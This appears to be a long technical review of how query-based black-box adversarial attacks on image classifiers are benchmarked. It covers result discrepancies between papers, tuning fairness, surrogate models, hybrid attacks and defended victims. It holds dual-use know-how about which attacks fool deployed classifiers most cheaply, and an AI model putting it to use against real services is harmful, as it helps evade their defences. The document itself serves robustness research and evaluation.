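The repaired runs used 1,000 images instead of 10,000, so the repair may not explain the whole difference. But sampling error alone is too small to explain it, because the failure rates fell by 3 to 7 percentage points and the standard error of each repaired rate is at most one point. The fault had made Bandits look worse in the paper that introduced the method, so a paper's errors don't always favour its own method.

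### Five results for one attack

Five papers report results for Bandits, with both its priors, against a ResNet-50. Their means range from 512 to 5,251 queries.

| Who ran Bandits | Images | Bound | Mean over successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 10,000 | not stated, probably 5 | 993 | 9.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1,000 | not stated; average length 5.00 | 5,251 | 19.5% |
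| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | 939 | 6.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,000 | √(0.001·D) | 512 | 3.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | the same 1,000 as Cheng and colleagues | 16.37 | 765 | 7.0% |

The looser bound probably explains why the last two means are lower. The 5,251 queries that Guo and colleagues report are harder to explain. That is more than five times the original figure, and the failure rate is twice as high.

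A higher query cap wouldn't explain why both the mean and the failure rate went up. It could raise the mean by letting slow attacks succeed instead of fail, but that would lower the failure rate. Including failures in the average wouldn't fully explain the higher mean either. If Guo and colleagues had counted each failure as 10,000 queries, the mean over successes would still have been (5,251 − 0.195 × 10,000) / 0.805 ≈ 4,100. The average perturbation length of 5.00 suggests that the bound was the same as in the original experiment, although a tighter one could explain both changes.

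The choice of images and the standardisation fault also seem to have too little effect to explain the difference. Repairing the fault changed the ResNet-50 mean by only about 5%. A different copy of the network or different image preparation could still be the cause.

The attack settings could have had a larger effect. Guo and colleagues say that they used the default settings, but Bandits has separate defaults for l2 and l∞ attacks. Ilyas and colleagues moved the image by 0.5 per round in l2 attacks and by 0.01 in l∞ attacks. An l2 attack run with the l∞ value would need at least 500 rounds, or 1,000 queries, to reach a distance of 5, compared with ten rounds at the correct value. There is no evidence that Guo and colleagues made this mistake. Andriushchenko and colleagues took their settings from the configuration files supplied with the code, and their result was close to the original.

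The discrepancy affects SimBA's main claim. Guo and colleagues reported that SimBA needed three to four times fewer queries than Bandits, based on mean query counts of 1,665 for SimBA and 1,283 for SimBA-DCT. Both means are higher than the original Bandits figure of 993, although both versions succeed on more images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran both attacks at ν = 5, SimBA-DCT averaged 582 queries over its successes and Bandits 939, but SimBA-DCT failed almost twice as often. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the means are 1,778 for SimBA-DCT and 1,555 for Bandits.

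Results for attacks other than Bandits also vary between papers. Yang and colleagues reran several attacks, using each attack's official code, on the same images that Cheng and colleagues used. Each cell below gives the mean from Cheng and colleagues, then the mean from the rerun. The last row is a version of P-RGF that draws its random directions on a coarser pixel grid, as Bandits does.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
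|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,718, 1,726 | 969, 1,632 | 1,081, 1,120 |
| Bandits | 874, 836 | 512, 765 | 278, 276 |
| RGF | 1,309, 1,314 | 673, 1,340 | 749, 823 |
| P-RGF | 745, 751 | 265, 230 | 331, 686 |
| P-RGF, coarse grid | 649, 637 | 232, 271 | 250, 393 |

On Inception-v3, all five means agree to within 5%, so the attack programs probably behaved alike, although the success rate for NES fell from 95.5% to 88.2%. The large differences on the other victims therefore more likely come from the networks and the images they received. In particular, Yang and colleagues used Inception-v3's image size for every victim.

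These differences change how many queries a surrogate appears to save. On VGG-16, adding a surrogate to RGF saved 56% of the queries in the original experiment but only 17% in the rerun. On ResNet-50, the saving rose from 61% to 83%. Comparing the P-RGF result from one paper with the RGF result from the other would give yet another figure.

### What equal tuning would require

The simplest fair procedure would be to try the same number of settings for every attack, using the same held-out images, bound and query cap. The experimenter would choose one goal for the search in advance, for example the lowest mean query count, counting each failure as the full cap. Without a common goal, one attack might end up with settings that favour a low median and another with settings that favour a high success rate. The paper would report all the values tried, as well as the ones chosen.

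Giving each attack the same number of tuning trials can still be unfair. GFCS has one setting to tune. The published Bandits settings list five, and trying every combination of just three values for each would take 3⁵ = 243 trials. Ten trials per attack would therefore search GFCS thoroughly and Bandits very sparsely. This comparison is still useful to readers who might count the difficulty of tuning against Bandits, since an attacker would face it too. Comparing the attacks at their best is also useful, but would mean tuning each one until further trials stopped helping.

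Tuning on the victim also takes queries. If an attacker tries ten step lengths on 100 images, at an average of 200 queries per image, the search uses 200,000 queries. A chosen step that saves 100 queries per image makes up for the search only after 2,000 more images. Andriushchenko and colleagues argued for this reason that even an approximate grid search takes too many queries against an unknown victim, and that an attack should work well over a wide range of settings. An attacker could instead tune on another network, as Ilyas and colleagues did when they chose settings on Inception-v3 and reused them on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The reported results would then include any loss in performance from a mismatch between the networks.

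Some experiments tuned the rival attacks about as much as the new one, or more. Ilyas and colleagues ran grid searches for both NES and Bandits. In their handwritten-digit experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a grid search over three settings for Bandits and searched over all of SimBA's settings, but kept Square Attack at its usual value. Extra tuning therefore can't explain Square Attack's large lead there. In their ImageNet comparison, they ran the rivals with suggested settings and Square Attack with the value that had worked best in tests on ImageNet images. Square Attack's results change little with that setting, so a large bias is unlikely.

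Tuning gets more attention in recent papers, though few measure its effect on black-box attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on defended models, left most settings of its ten transfer attacks at the library defaults. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026), which compared attacks on a small handwritten-digit classifier, chose the settings that performed best for each method. It lists four learning rates but only one value for the number of queries per iteration, so a method that works better with a different number could still be at a disadvantage. *SORA* (2026), about training classifiers to resist attacks, reports spending at least as much time tuning many of the rival methods as its own. It also warns that repeated tuning can overfit the test data even when researchers keep a separate validation set.

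*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) measured how the number of inner iterations affects four transfer attacks. Raising it towards 15 greatly improved the success rate of all four, so a comparison would favour an attack that was given more inner iterations than the others. These attacks don't query the victim model while building an image, so the experiment doesn't show how this setting affects query counts.

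The victim's settings matter too. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) studied how a classifier's training settings (learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size) affect its resistance to query-based attacks, but it did not tune the attacks. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) compared attacks on networks that classify linked data, such as papers that cite each other. For six attacks on one type of network, tuning the victim rather than fixing its configuration changed individual results by up to 15.3 points, but changed no attack's average rank by more than a third of a place. Rankings can therefore stay nearly the same even when settings change the scores considerably. No one has shown that this holds for query counts on image classifiers, where retuning P-RGF was enough to put it ahead of ODS-RGF on ResNet-50.

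## Is it fair to compare attackers who know different things?

Two attacks with equally good settings can still differ in what the attacker has before the first query. GFCS starts with at least one trained network to take gradients from, while Square Attack starts with none. The fixed-bound test measures both on the same scale because it counts only queries to the victim model.

### What the count leaves free

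The query count does not include the surrogate, the images and labels used to train it, or however many gradients the attacker computes on it. It also leaves out earlier queries to the victim, unless the experimenter decides to include them.

It is fairly realistic to assume that an attacker on an ImageNet classifier has a surrogate model, since anyone can download a pretrained network. Suya and colleagues warn that pretrained models may not be available in other fields, especially security-critical ones. An attacker in those fields might have to collect data and train a surrogate from scratch.

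Attackers needed queries to train early surrogates. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, describes a method in which the attacker holds part of the victim's training data, sends it to the victim for labels and trains a surrogate on the answers. A later version uses between 1% and 100% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, using all of it would take at least 50,000 queries before the attack on any particular image began.

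Attacks without a surrogate also rely on knowledge that the query count doesn't measure. Lord and colleagues point out that Square Attack's patterns draw on practical experience of what tends to fool convolutional networks, and all the victim models in these tests are convolutional. This general knowledge is built into Square Attack's code, whereas a surrogate provides information about the particular image under attack.

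### What is a surrogate worth?

The cleanest way to measure a surrogate's value is to run the same search with and without one. Tashiro and colleagues did this with RGF, which estimates gradients from random directions, on 300 ImageNet images. They attacked a ResNet-50, used a ResNet-34 as the surrogate and set the l2 bound to 12.27. Each cell gives the mean number of queries, then the success rate.

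| Attack | Surrogate | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | none | 633, 100% | 3,141, 99.3% |
| P-RGF | ResNet-34 | 211, 100% | 2,296, 97.0% |
| ODS-RGF | ResNet-34 | 133, 100% | 1,043, 99.3% |

In untargeted attacks, the same surrogate reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of 3 in P-RGF and almost 5 in ODS-RGF, so a surrogate's value depends on how the attack uses it. Its value can also depend on which surrogate it is, since P-RGF had the lower median query count on ResNet-50 when Lord and colleagues gave both attacks a ResNet-152 surrogate and the same settings.

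An attacker may also have several surrogates. When Lord and colleagues removed the ODS fallback from GFCS, the attack succeeded on 38% to 76% of images with one surrogate, depending on the victim, and on 80% to 99% with four. With four, the attack has three more gradients to try whenever the first one fails. Using four surrogates instead of one also lowered the full GFCS attack's median on Inception-v3 from 18 queries to 9 and raised its success rate from 98.60% to 99.40%.

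The surrogates also differed in architecture. The single surrogate was a ResNet-152, while the group of four consisted of VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. Against ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-152, the rival attacks all did worse with the four. The median number of queries rose from 11 to 14 for SimBA-ODS with a step of 2, and from 33 to 44 for ODS-RGF. One surrogate that closely resembles the victim can be more useful than several that don't, at least to an attack that picks among them at random.

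Yang and colleagues ran SimBA++ against Inception-v3 with different surrogates, one at a time. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the attack averaged 373 queries with a ResNet-152, 366 with a ResNet-101, 357 with a ResNet-50 and 462 with a VGG-16. Attackers described as having "one ImageNet surrogate" can therefore differ by more than a quarter in their average query counts.

An attack with a surrogate can also need more queries than one without. In the same experiments, Square Attack averaged 410 queries on Inception-v3, and the coarse-grid version of P-RGF averaged 731 despite its surrogate. Plain RGF averaged 1,513, so the surrogate did help P-RGF, but not enough to make up for RGF needing far more queries than Square Attack.

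### Why ImageNet suits surrogate attacks

All the surrogates and victims in Lord and colleagues' main tests were pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs, which makes them more likely to respond to similar features.

The shared classes also matter because GFCS uses the surrogate's scores for the victim's top two classes. If these are two breeds of dog, the surrogate needs an output for each breed. A surrogate trained on other classes doesn't have these outputs, so the attacker would have to match the two sets of labels. ODS doesn't need this matching because it mixes whatever outputs the surrogate has.

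Tashiro and colleagues tested ODS with less suitable surrogates. They trained five ResNet-18 networks only on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with those of the attacked images. They then used the networks to guide the Boundary Attack, which minimises the perturbation. The table gives the median l2 distance after 10,000 queries, so lower is better.

| Directions used by the Boundary Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
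|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.30 | 27.05 |
| ODS, five surrogates trained on 100 other classes | 0.98 | 8.39 |
| ODS, four surrogates trained on all of ImageNet | 0.57 | 3.76 |

The restricted surrogates still provided most of the benefit, though a smaller share of it in targeted attacks. The test was fairly mild, because the victim had learned all 1,000 classes and so had probably trained on the surrogates' images too, and those images came from the same kind of collection. The two sets of surrogates also differed in number and architecture, so the data alone may not explain the gap between them.

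Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks succeed much less often when the attacker's data overlaps little with the victim's. They found no attack designed for an attacker who has plenty of data but whose data overlaps only partly or not at all with the victim's, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Query counts measured with ImageNet surrogates are therefore probably too low for an attacker whose surrogate was trained on a different dataset.

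### Spreading the cost of learning over many images

LeBA raises another problem with counting queries, because it can learn from the victim before the test begins. In Lord and colleagues' tests, its median of 27 queries on Inception-v3 excludes all the queries it sent to the victim while learning.

Yang and colleagues reported that the learning stage averaged 302.3 queries per image on Inception-v3, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries. That is 302,300 queries for 1,000 images. With the frozen surrogate, the attack then averaged 171.0 queries per image on 1,000 new images, compared with 212.5 for SimBA++, which is the same attack with the original surrogate.

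If the attacker goes on to attack N new images, the average cost per image is

171.0 + 302,300 / N.

The table also includes DisGUIDE, a more query-intensive way to learn about a model. It copies the model through queries without any training data, and Suya and colleagues report that it needs at least 4 million queries for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| New images attacked | LeBA learning queries per image | LeBA total per image | Copying queries per image, at 4 million |
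|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,230 | 30,401 | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 302.3 | 473.3 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.0 | 174.0 | 40 |

For an attacker who wants only ten adversarial examples, learning first would use far more queries than it saves. LeBA saves 41.5 queries per image compared with SimBA++, so it takes about 7,300 new images to make up for the 302,300 queries used in preparation. Against ResNet-50, it saves only 13.2 queries per image and takes about 14,300 images to make up for its preparation. Against VGG-16, it saves 2.4 queries per image, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of SimBA++ on Yang and colleagues' first set of images, so learning may not have helped there at all.

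Counting the queries used for learning would also change the comparison with GFCS. Lord and colleagues don't report how many LeBA used in their experiment, but suppose it was 302,300 there too. Spread over 2,000 test images, that adds about 151 queries per image and raises LeBA's median on Inception-v3 from 27 to 178. The medians for SimBA++ and GFCS, which don't learn beforehand, stay at 59 and 18.

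Counting the learning queries against later attacks assumes that the attacker had no other use for the first 1,000 images. But LeBA also found adversarial examples for 99.4% of those images, averaging 302.3 queries per image, compared with 373.3 for SimBA++. An attacker who wanted those examples anyway would have used about 71,000 fewer queries than with SimBA++ during the learning stage, and would also have gained the improved surrogate. Researchers can cover both cases by reporting the learning queries separately and stating whether the learning images count as targets.

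### Two ways to describe the attacker

Mahmood and Rathbun propose a "threat vector" to show when success rates from different papers are comparable. It has three entries, each 0 or 1, for the conditions that a success must meet: misclassification (w_c), a query limit (w_q) and a perturbation limit (w_ν). If an attack uses Q queries to produce a change δ, it succeeds when

- the victim misclassifies the image, or w_c = 0;
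- w_q · (B − Q) ≥ 0;
- w_ν · ‖δ‖ ≤ ν.

Setting an entry to 0 makes its condition true for every image. The fixed-bound test with a query cap is [1, 1, 1].

Their example compares Square Attack with an attack called ZO-ADMM on Inception-v3. Square Attack, with the vector [1, 0, 1], had to stay within an l2 bound of 5, while ZO-ADMM, with [1, 0, 0], could change the image by any amount and still succeed. ZO-ADMM's higher success rate, 100% (98% in the survey's table) against 92.2%, therefore doesn't show that it is the stronger attack.

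The survey applies the vector somewhat inconsistently. It gives Square Attack a 0 for the query limit, but the Square Attack experiment stopped each attack at 10,000 queries, so the entry should be 1.

The more serious problem for this comparison is that the threat vector has no entry for what the attacker knows. Mahmood and Rathbun compare Square Attack and TREMBA at an l∞ bound of 0.05, where they need means of 73 and 27 queries. Both attacks have the same threat vector, and the survey's only caveat is that the victim networks differed slightly. But Tashiro and colleagues explain that TREMBA uses surrogate models to learn a compact space of promising changes before it queries the victim. Some of its lead may come from that preparation.

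Suya and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker has instead of by what counts as success. Their taxonomy has four dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Query access | none before the final attempt, or interactive |
| Feedback, if interactive | label only, scores of the top k classes, or scores of all classes |
| Quality of the attacker's data | no, partial or complete overlap with the victim's training distribution |
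| Quantity of the attacker's data | too little to train a useful model, or enough |

These values give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. Overlap refers to the kind of data and the labels, so an attacker can have complete overlap without having any images from the victim's training set.

An attacker with a pretrained surrogate is harder to classify, because they may have no data at all. Suya and colleagues record the quantity of data as insufficient in this case and judge its quality by what the surrogate was trained on. By this rule, GFCS with ImageNet surrogates and Square Attack both have insufficient data, but GFCS has complete overlap and Square Attack has none. The taxonomy therefore separates two attacks that the threat vector treats as equivalent, but it does not cover the query limit or the bound, so a full description needs both frameworks.

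Neither framework settles how to count LeBA's learning queries. The taxonomy puts attacks that use a fixed pretrained surrogate in the same cell as attacks that refine a surrogate using the victim model's outputs.

### A claim that did not survive a better baseline

Tashiro and colleagues compared ODS-RGF, which had four surrogate networks, with Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues used their taxonomy to re-examine the result and asked what would happen if Square Attack's user had the same four networks.

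They built the simplest attack they could from these parts and called it Hybrid-Square. It first creates adversarial examples on the surrogates and tries them on the victim, then runs the ordinary Square Attack on the images where they failed. The test followed Tashiro and colleagues' set-up, with targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 under an l∞ bound.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
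|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | four | 100% | 117 |

Hybrid-Square needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and had no failures. Suya and others had published a similar design before ODS-RGF appeared. The original paper's comparison had therefore measured the value of having surrogates more than that of ODS-RGF's way of using them.

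ODS-RGF's original lead over Square Attack was fragile even without the new baseline. Tashiro and colleagues used 300 images and a cap of 60,000 queries for targeted attacks, so ODS-RGF's 97.7% success rate means seven failures. Counting each failure as 60,000 queries would add 1,400 to the mean. The published mean is only 1,242, so it must exclude the failures. Including them raises it to about 2,600, above Square Attack's 2,317. Tashiro and colleagues called the two attacks comparable in the l∞ norm and based their stronger claim on the l2 results.

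At an l2 bound of 5, ODS-RGF had a much clearer lead over Square Attack, averaging 144 queries against 647 in untargeted attacks and 1,285 against 11,647 in targeted ones. Suya and colleagues did not test Hybrid-Square at that bound, but we can roughly estimate its performance from Yang and colleagues' results on Inception-v3 at the looser l2 bound. A transfer attack alone fooled the victim on 49.0% of images, and Square Attack averaged 410 queries with failures included. Checking each transferred image takes one query, so a hybrid should average at most about 411. If the remaining 51% of images were no harder than average, it would need about 0.51 × 410 + 1 ≈ 210. LeBA's 302 lies between these figures, so a simple hybrid might beat it, but the images on which transfer fails are probably harder than average.

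### When scores helped less than labels

Many commercial services return scores for only the most likely classes. Clarifai, for example, returns at most 200. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found only one designed for such top-k feedback, a version of NES from 2018.

Limiting feedback to the top k scores makes little difference to most untargeted attacks. They need the score of the correct class, which remains the top class until the attack succeeds. An attack that tracks the margin, such as GFCS, needs the top two scores. In a targeted attack, the chosen class may start outside the top k, so the attacker can't see its score.

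The NES version avoids this problem by starting from an image of the target class and moving gradually towards the original image while keeping the target class among the visible scores. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way. NES uses a fixed threshold on the loss to decide when to shrink the perturbation. This did not work for Square Attack, so they used a threshold that starts at 1 and halves after ten unsuccessful iterations in a row.

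When the attacks could see only the top class and its score and were capped at 100,000 queries, the adapted Square Attack succeeded on more than 30% of images and clearly beat the NES version at high query counts. But for most query counts it did worse than SignFlip, a hard-label attack that keeps the image in the target class and ignores the score.

An attacker who sees a label and a score can ignore the score and run SignFlip, so the best possible attack with the score can't be worse than the best one without it. The experimental result must therefore reflect a weakness in the top-k attacks. Suya and colleagues conclude that a new attack should be compared with baselines that use only part of the available information, as well as those designed for all of it. They also tried to add the score to hard-label attacks, but their preliminary experiments suggest that this is not straightforward.

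### Compare within one level of knowledge, or across levels?

Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only under the same threat model, and adapting older attacks to use any extra knowledge available to the new one. This is the right approach for a paper that claims a better search method. Without it, a new attack can win simply because its user knows more, as Hybrid-Square showed.

Even attackers in the same cell of the taxonomy can have surrogates of very different value, so a fair test has to give every attack the same surrogate networks. Researchers also have to adapt the older attacks, and a poor adaptation makes a weak baseline. Square Attack was easy to combine with surrogates but needed a new threshold rule for top-k feedback, and even with that rule it did worse than a method that received less information.

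Comparisons across levels of knowledge instead show how much the knowledge helps an attacker. A company needs this comparison to decide whether its service should return scores or only labels. Suya and colleagues report that the best hard-label attack succeeds about 20% of the time within 10,000 queries in the targeted setting, while attacks that see every score almost always succeed. Returning only labels would therefore make this kind of attack much harder, at least until someone finds a better hard-label method.

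To measure how much a surrogate helps, an experiment should add or remove it while keeping the search, images, bound and settings the same. The RGF experiment comes close to this, and untargeted ODS-RGF saved 500 queries per image. If copying an ImageNet victim took 4 million queries and produced a surrogate as useful as the ResNet-34, both of which are assumptions, the copy would have to be used on 8,000 images to save as many queries as it took to make.

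Lord and colleagues take no side on whether an attacker would realistically have both class scores and a good surrogate. They call the question controversial and say their interest is analytical. They argue that researchers who study this setting should know how easy it is, since even one surrogate reduces the median to a handful of queries.

Lord and colleagues are also interested in how similar the networks are. GFCS takes every direction from a surrogate, so it can succeed quickly only if the surrogate and the victim respond to similar changes in the image. Seen this way, the surrogate is part of what the experiment studies, and the success rate with gradients alone is a rough measure of similarity. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, that rate was highest for ResNet-50, its closest relative among the victims, and lowest for Inception-v3. The measure is only rough because Inception-v3 also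 takes larger images and may simply be harder to fool. They suggest looking for networks on which the attack fails, since these would have learned different responses from the surrogates.

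## Do the rankings hold on other victims?

Most of the query counts so far come from attacks on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. All three are convolutional networks from 2014 and 2015, and most tests used versions with no defence. On a different victim, every attack could need more queries, or the increase could be larger for some attacks than others and so change their ranking.

To separate these two effects, take two attacks A and B, let Q(v) be an attack's median number of queries on victim v, and compute

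r(v) = Q_A(v) / Q_B(v).

If a new victim is twice as hard for both attacks, r stays the same. The order changes only if r crosses 1.

In the tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues at ν = 5, SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all failed more often on Inception-v3 than on ResNet-50, by 23, more than 6 and 3 percentage points respectively. Square Attack still failed least often and SimBA most often. The three attacks kept this order on the handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks.

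### Agreement among the standard victims

The ranking of surrogate attacks changes more readily between victims. Lord and colleagues tested five of these attacks with one surrogate on all three standard networks. With steps of length 2 for SimBA-ODS and the retuned settings for P-RGF, the order by median query count was the same on VGG-16 and Inception-v3: GFCS, SimBA-ODS, SimBA++, ODS-RGF, P-RGF. On ResNet-50, SimBA++ ranked ahead of SimBA-ODS, and P-RGF ahead of ODS-RGF.

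SimBA++ needed 2.0 times as many queries as SimBA-ODS on VGG-16 and 1.6 times as many on Inception-v3, but only 0.45 times as many on ResNet-50. SimBA++ probably did better on ResNet-50 because the surrogate, a ResNet-152, closely resembles it, which should help SimBA++'s transfer attacks.

The other swap depends on the surrogates as well as the victim. With four surrogates, P-RGF had a lower median query count than ODS-RGF on both ResNet-50 (24 against 44) and Inception-v3 (60 against 77). With only one surrogate, P-RGF had the higher median on Inception-v3. A ranking of surrogate attacks therefore applies to a particular pairing of victim and surrogates, although GFCS came first in all of these pairings.

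### Other data, a hardened network and chosen targets

Lord and colleagues also tested GFCS outside the standard set-up, and it needed the fewest queries each time. The CIFAR-10 test shows that it can keep its lead on another dataset, but the victim there was a deeper version of the surrogate, which favours attacks that rely on their surrogate.

Another test attacked an Inception-v3 trained partly on adversarial examples so that it would learn to classify them correctly, a method called adversarial training. The attacks used four ordinary surrogates and ran on 800 images that the victim classified correctly. GFCS was again the most efficient.

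This victim was only mildly hardened, because its developers trained it on attacks that take a single step along the gradient. They acknowledged that white-box attacks with many steps could still fool it. GFCS also takes many steps, so its success here is weak evidence that it would fool networks trained against stronger attacks.

For targeted attacks, Lord and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and drew each target class at random from the incorrect classes. They replaced the margin with the logarithm of the target class's probability, so that the attack raised the target relative to every other class. GFCS kept a large lead over SimBA-ODS, but that was the only rival tested, so the test can't show whether the wider ranking holds for targeted attacks.

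### A benchmark with newer victims

Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench to run many attacks through shared code, including 16 score-based and 13 hard-label attacks that query the victim. The code for each attack differs only in core steps, such as generating a perturbation, which reduces the risk that differences in image preparation or query counting will determine a ranking. The team used the settings from the original papers where available and otherwise searched for reasonable values.

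| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary victims | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 |
| Adversarially trained victims | three ResNet-50 networks | two WideResNet networks |
| Test images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| l2 bound | 3 | 1 for hard-label attacks |
| Query cap | 10,000 untargeted, 100,000 targeted | the same |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. It splits an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and uses a mechanism called attention to relate each patch to all the others. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers.

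The ImageNet bound is tighter than either of the usual bounds. At 224 × 224 pixels, ν = 3 allows a root-mean-square change of 2.0 steps out of 255, compared with 3.3 for ν = 5. The CIFAR-10 bound allows 4.6 steps, so a difference in results between the two datasets may come from the bounds as well as the images.

MCG was the best score-based attack in the paper's overview of ResNet-50 results, which covers both norms and both kinds of goal. It uses surrogates to train a network that generates perturbations, adapts both this generator and a surrogate during the attack, and then switches to an existing query attack. P-RGF was close behind. Among attacks without surrogates, Square Attack was the best random-search method, and SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient by flipping groups of pixels, was the best gradient-estimation method. The best hard-label attack was CISA, which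 also uses a surrogate.

P-RGF ranks high in BlackboxBench, although it was among the surrogate attacks that needed the most queries in the GFCS experiments. It may rank higher in BlackboxBench mainly because the benchmark omits its strongest competitors, GFCS, SimBA-ODS, SimBA++ and LeBA. Without GFCS, its results can't show whether that attack still needs the fewest queries on other victims.

The l2 results also need some care because Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one. The Parsimonious attack, for example, searches the corners of the l∞ region, where every value changes by the maximum amount. A poor l2 result for such an attack may reflect its adaptation to l2 more than the original idea.

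### Are transformers harder to attack?

Zheng and colleagues compared architectures by running untargeted attacks on the five ordinary ImageNet victims at an l∞ bound of 0.03. For most attacks, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 were the hardest to attack, and ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were the easiest. The paper includes this comparison only under l∞, and the l2 tables for individual victims are on an online leaderboard.

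Inception-v3 was an exception. It resisted Bandits, Parsimonious, AdvFlow and the hard-label attack Sign-OPT about as well as the newer networks did, and sometimes better. So the newer networks didn't slow every attack by the same factor. That alone doesn't imply a new ranking, because r can change a lot without crossing 1. The paper draws no conclusion about whether the ranking changed.

Their measure of difficulty is the average number of queries divided by the success rate. They average only over successful attacks, so the ratio understates the number of queries used in failed ones. An attack that succeeds on half the images with an average of 500 queries gets a score of 1,000. With a cap of 10,000 queries, an attacker would use an average of 10,500 per adversarial example, because there is one failure for each success and each failure uses the full cap.

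Zheng and colleagues suggest that the newer networks are harder to attack because their decision boundaries are less fragmented. They drew the boundaries on planes through three random images. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 divided the planes into many small regions, while Inception-v3, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 had larger, more continuous ones. An image in the middle of a large region has to move further to change class. The explanation is plausible, but a plane shows only two of an image's 150,528 dimensions, and an attack can move in any of them.

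The networks also differ in training and accuracy. ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 classify 84% and 81% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, against 76% for ResNet-50. *RobustBlack*, the benchmark of attacks on defended models, gives a cleaner comparison of architectures. It includes two ConvNeXts and two Swin transformers, which apply attention within small windows of the image, and one research team trained all four to resist attacks. Square Attack succeeded on 8.6% to 8.9% of images against all four, so being a transformer made almost no difference, at least for these hardened networks.

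Surrogate attacks depend on the transformer responding to the same changes as the surrogate. Zheng and colleagues measured transfer between every pair of 12 networks, three each from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families. Adversarial examples transferred well within each family. Between families, whether a network was convolutional or a transformer was a poor predictor of transfer. For instance, examples transferred well in both directions between ConvNeXt and Swin, although only ConvNeXt is convolutional.

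The team found that the perturbations themselves were a better predictor of transfer. They modelled the distribution of perturbations that tend to fool each network, then measured how far these distributions differed between pairs of networks. Pairs with similar distributions had high transfer rates. An attacker could use this measure to choose surrogates, but would also have to model the victim, which would take queries.

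### Victims trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training changes the ranking much more than architecture does. *RobustBlack* ran 13 attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an l∞ bound of 4/255. Nine were transfer attacks, which send nothing to the victim until the final attempt. The other four were Square Attack, the hard-label attack SignFlip, TREMBA and BASES. Square Attack and SignFlip had a cap of 1,000 queries. TREMBA and BASES combine surrogates with queries, and BASES adjusts the weight of each surrogate according to the victim's outputs.

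The table gives success rates for these four and for LGV, the strongest transfer attack on the ordinary network. The last column is for a Swin transformer with one of the strongest defences in the study. All the surrogates here had ordinary training.

| Attack | Surrogate models | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | one, retrained into many | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
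| TREMBA | four | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | ten | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| Square Attack | none | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | none | 40% or less | 4.29% | 1.65% |

The hardened victims were much harder for every attack to fool, and the order of the attacks changed too. The attacks with surrogates came first on the ordinary ResNet-50 but were among the weakest on the hardened one, where Square Attack succeeded more than four times as often as either TREMBA or BASES. Even SignFlip, which uses only labels, beat both of them.

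Square Attack's 79% is uncertain, because the paper also gives 79% as the attack's success rate at the looser bound of 16/255. The ranking changes whatever the correct figure is, because SignFlip moves ahead of TREMBA and BASES.

With four times their usual query budget, TREMBA and BASES still succeeded against the hardened ResNet-50 only 5.24% and 2.56% of the time, so a shortage of queries doesn't explain the collapse. Loosening the bound to 16/255 helped TREMBA more. It reached 32.67%, then 37.79% with twice as many queries, while BASES stayed at about 14%.

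The ordinary surrogates were the larger problem for BASES, because their weaknesses differ from those of a hardened victim. *RobustBlack* found that the gradients of hardened networks align better with each other than with those of ordinary networks. With hardened surrogates, BASES succeeded on 12.55% of images against the Swin-L, compared with 8.65% for Square Attack. The same surrogates reduced BASES's success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.08% to 17.94%.

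The ranking of BASES and Square Attack on the Swin-L depends on whether the attacker correctly guesses how the model was trained. The guess was unusually good in this experiment because one of the hardened surrogates was a smaller Swin from the same team. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained could use a few queries to test both hardened and standard surrogates, or choose Square Attack, which doesn't require a guess.

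Zheng and colleagues' results were more favourable to surrogate attacks. Against their defended victims, which included two adversarially trained networks, MCG still had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries of the score-based attacks. Its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on the ordinary ResNet-50. These were targeted attacks, which should be harder.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. The l∞ bound was 0.03, nearly twice 4/255, and the cap was 100,000 queries. MCG also updates its surrogate from the victim's outputs and can fall back on an ordinary query attack, so a poor surrogate slows it without determining whether it succeeds. The two benchmarks are compatible if surrogates stop helping on hardened victims but a well-designed attack can recover from a poor surrogate.

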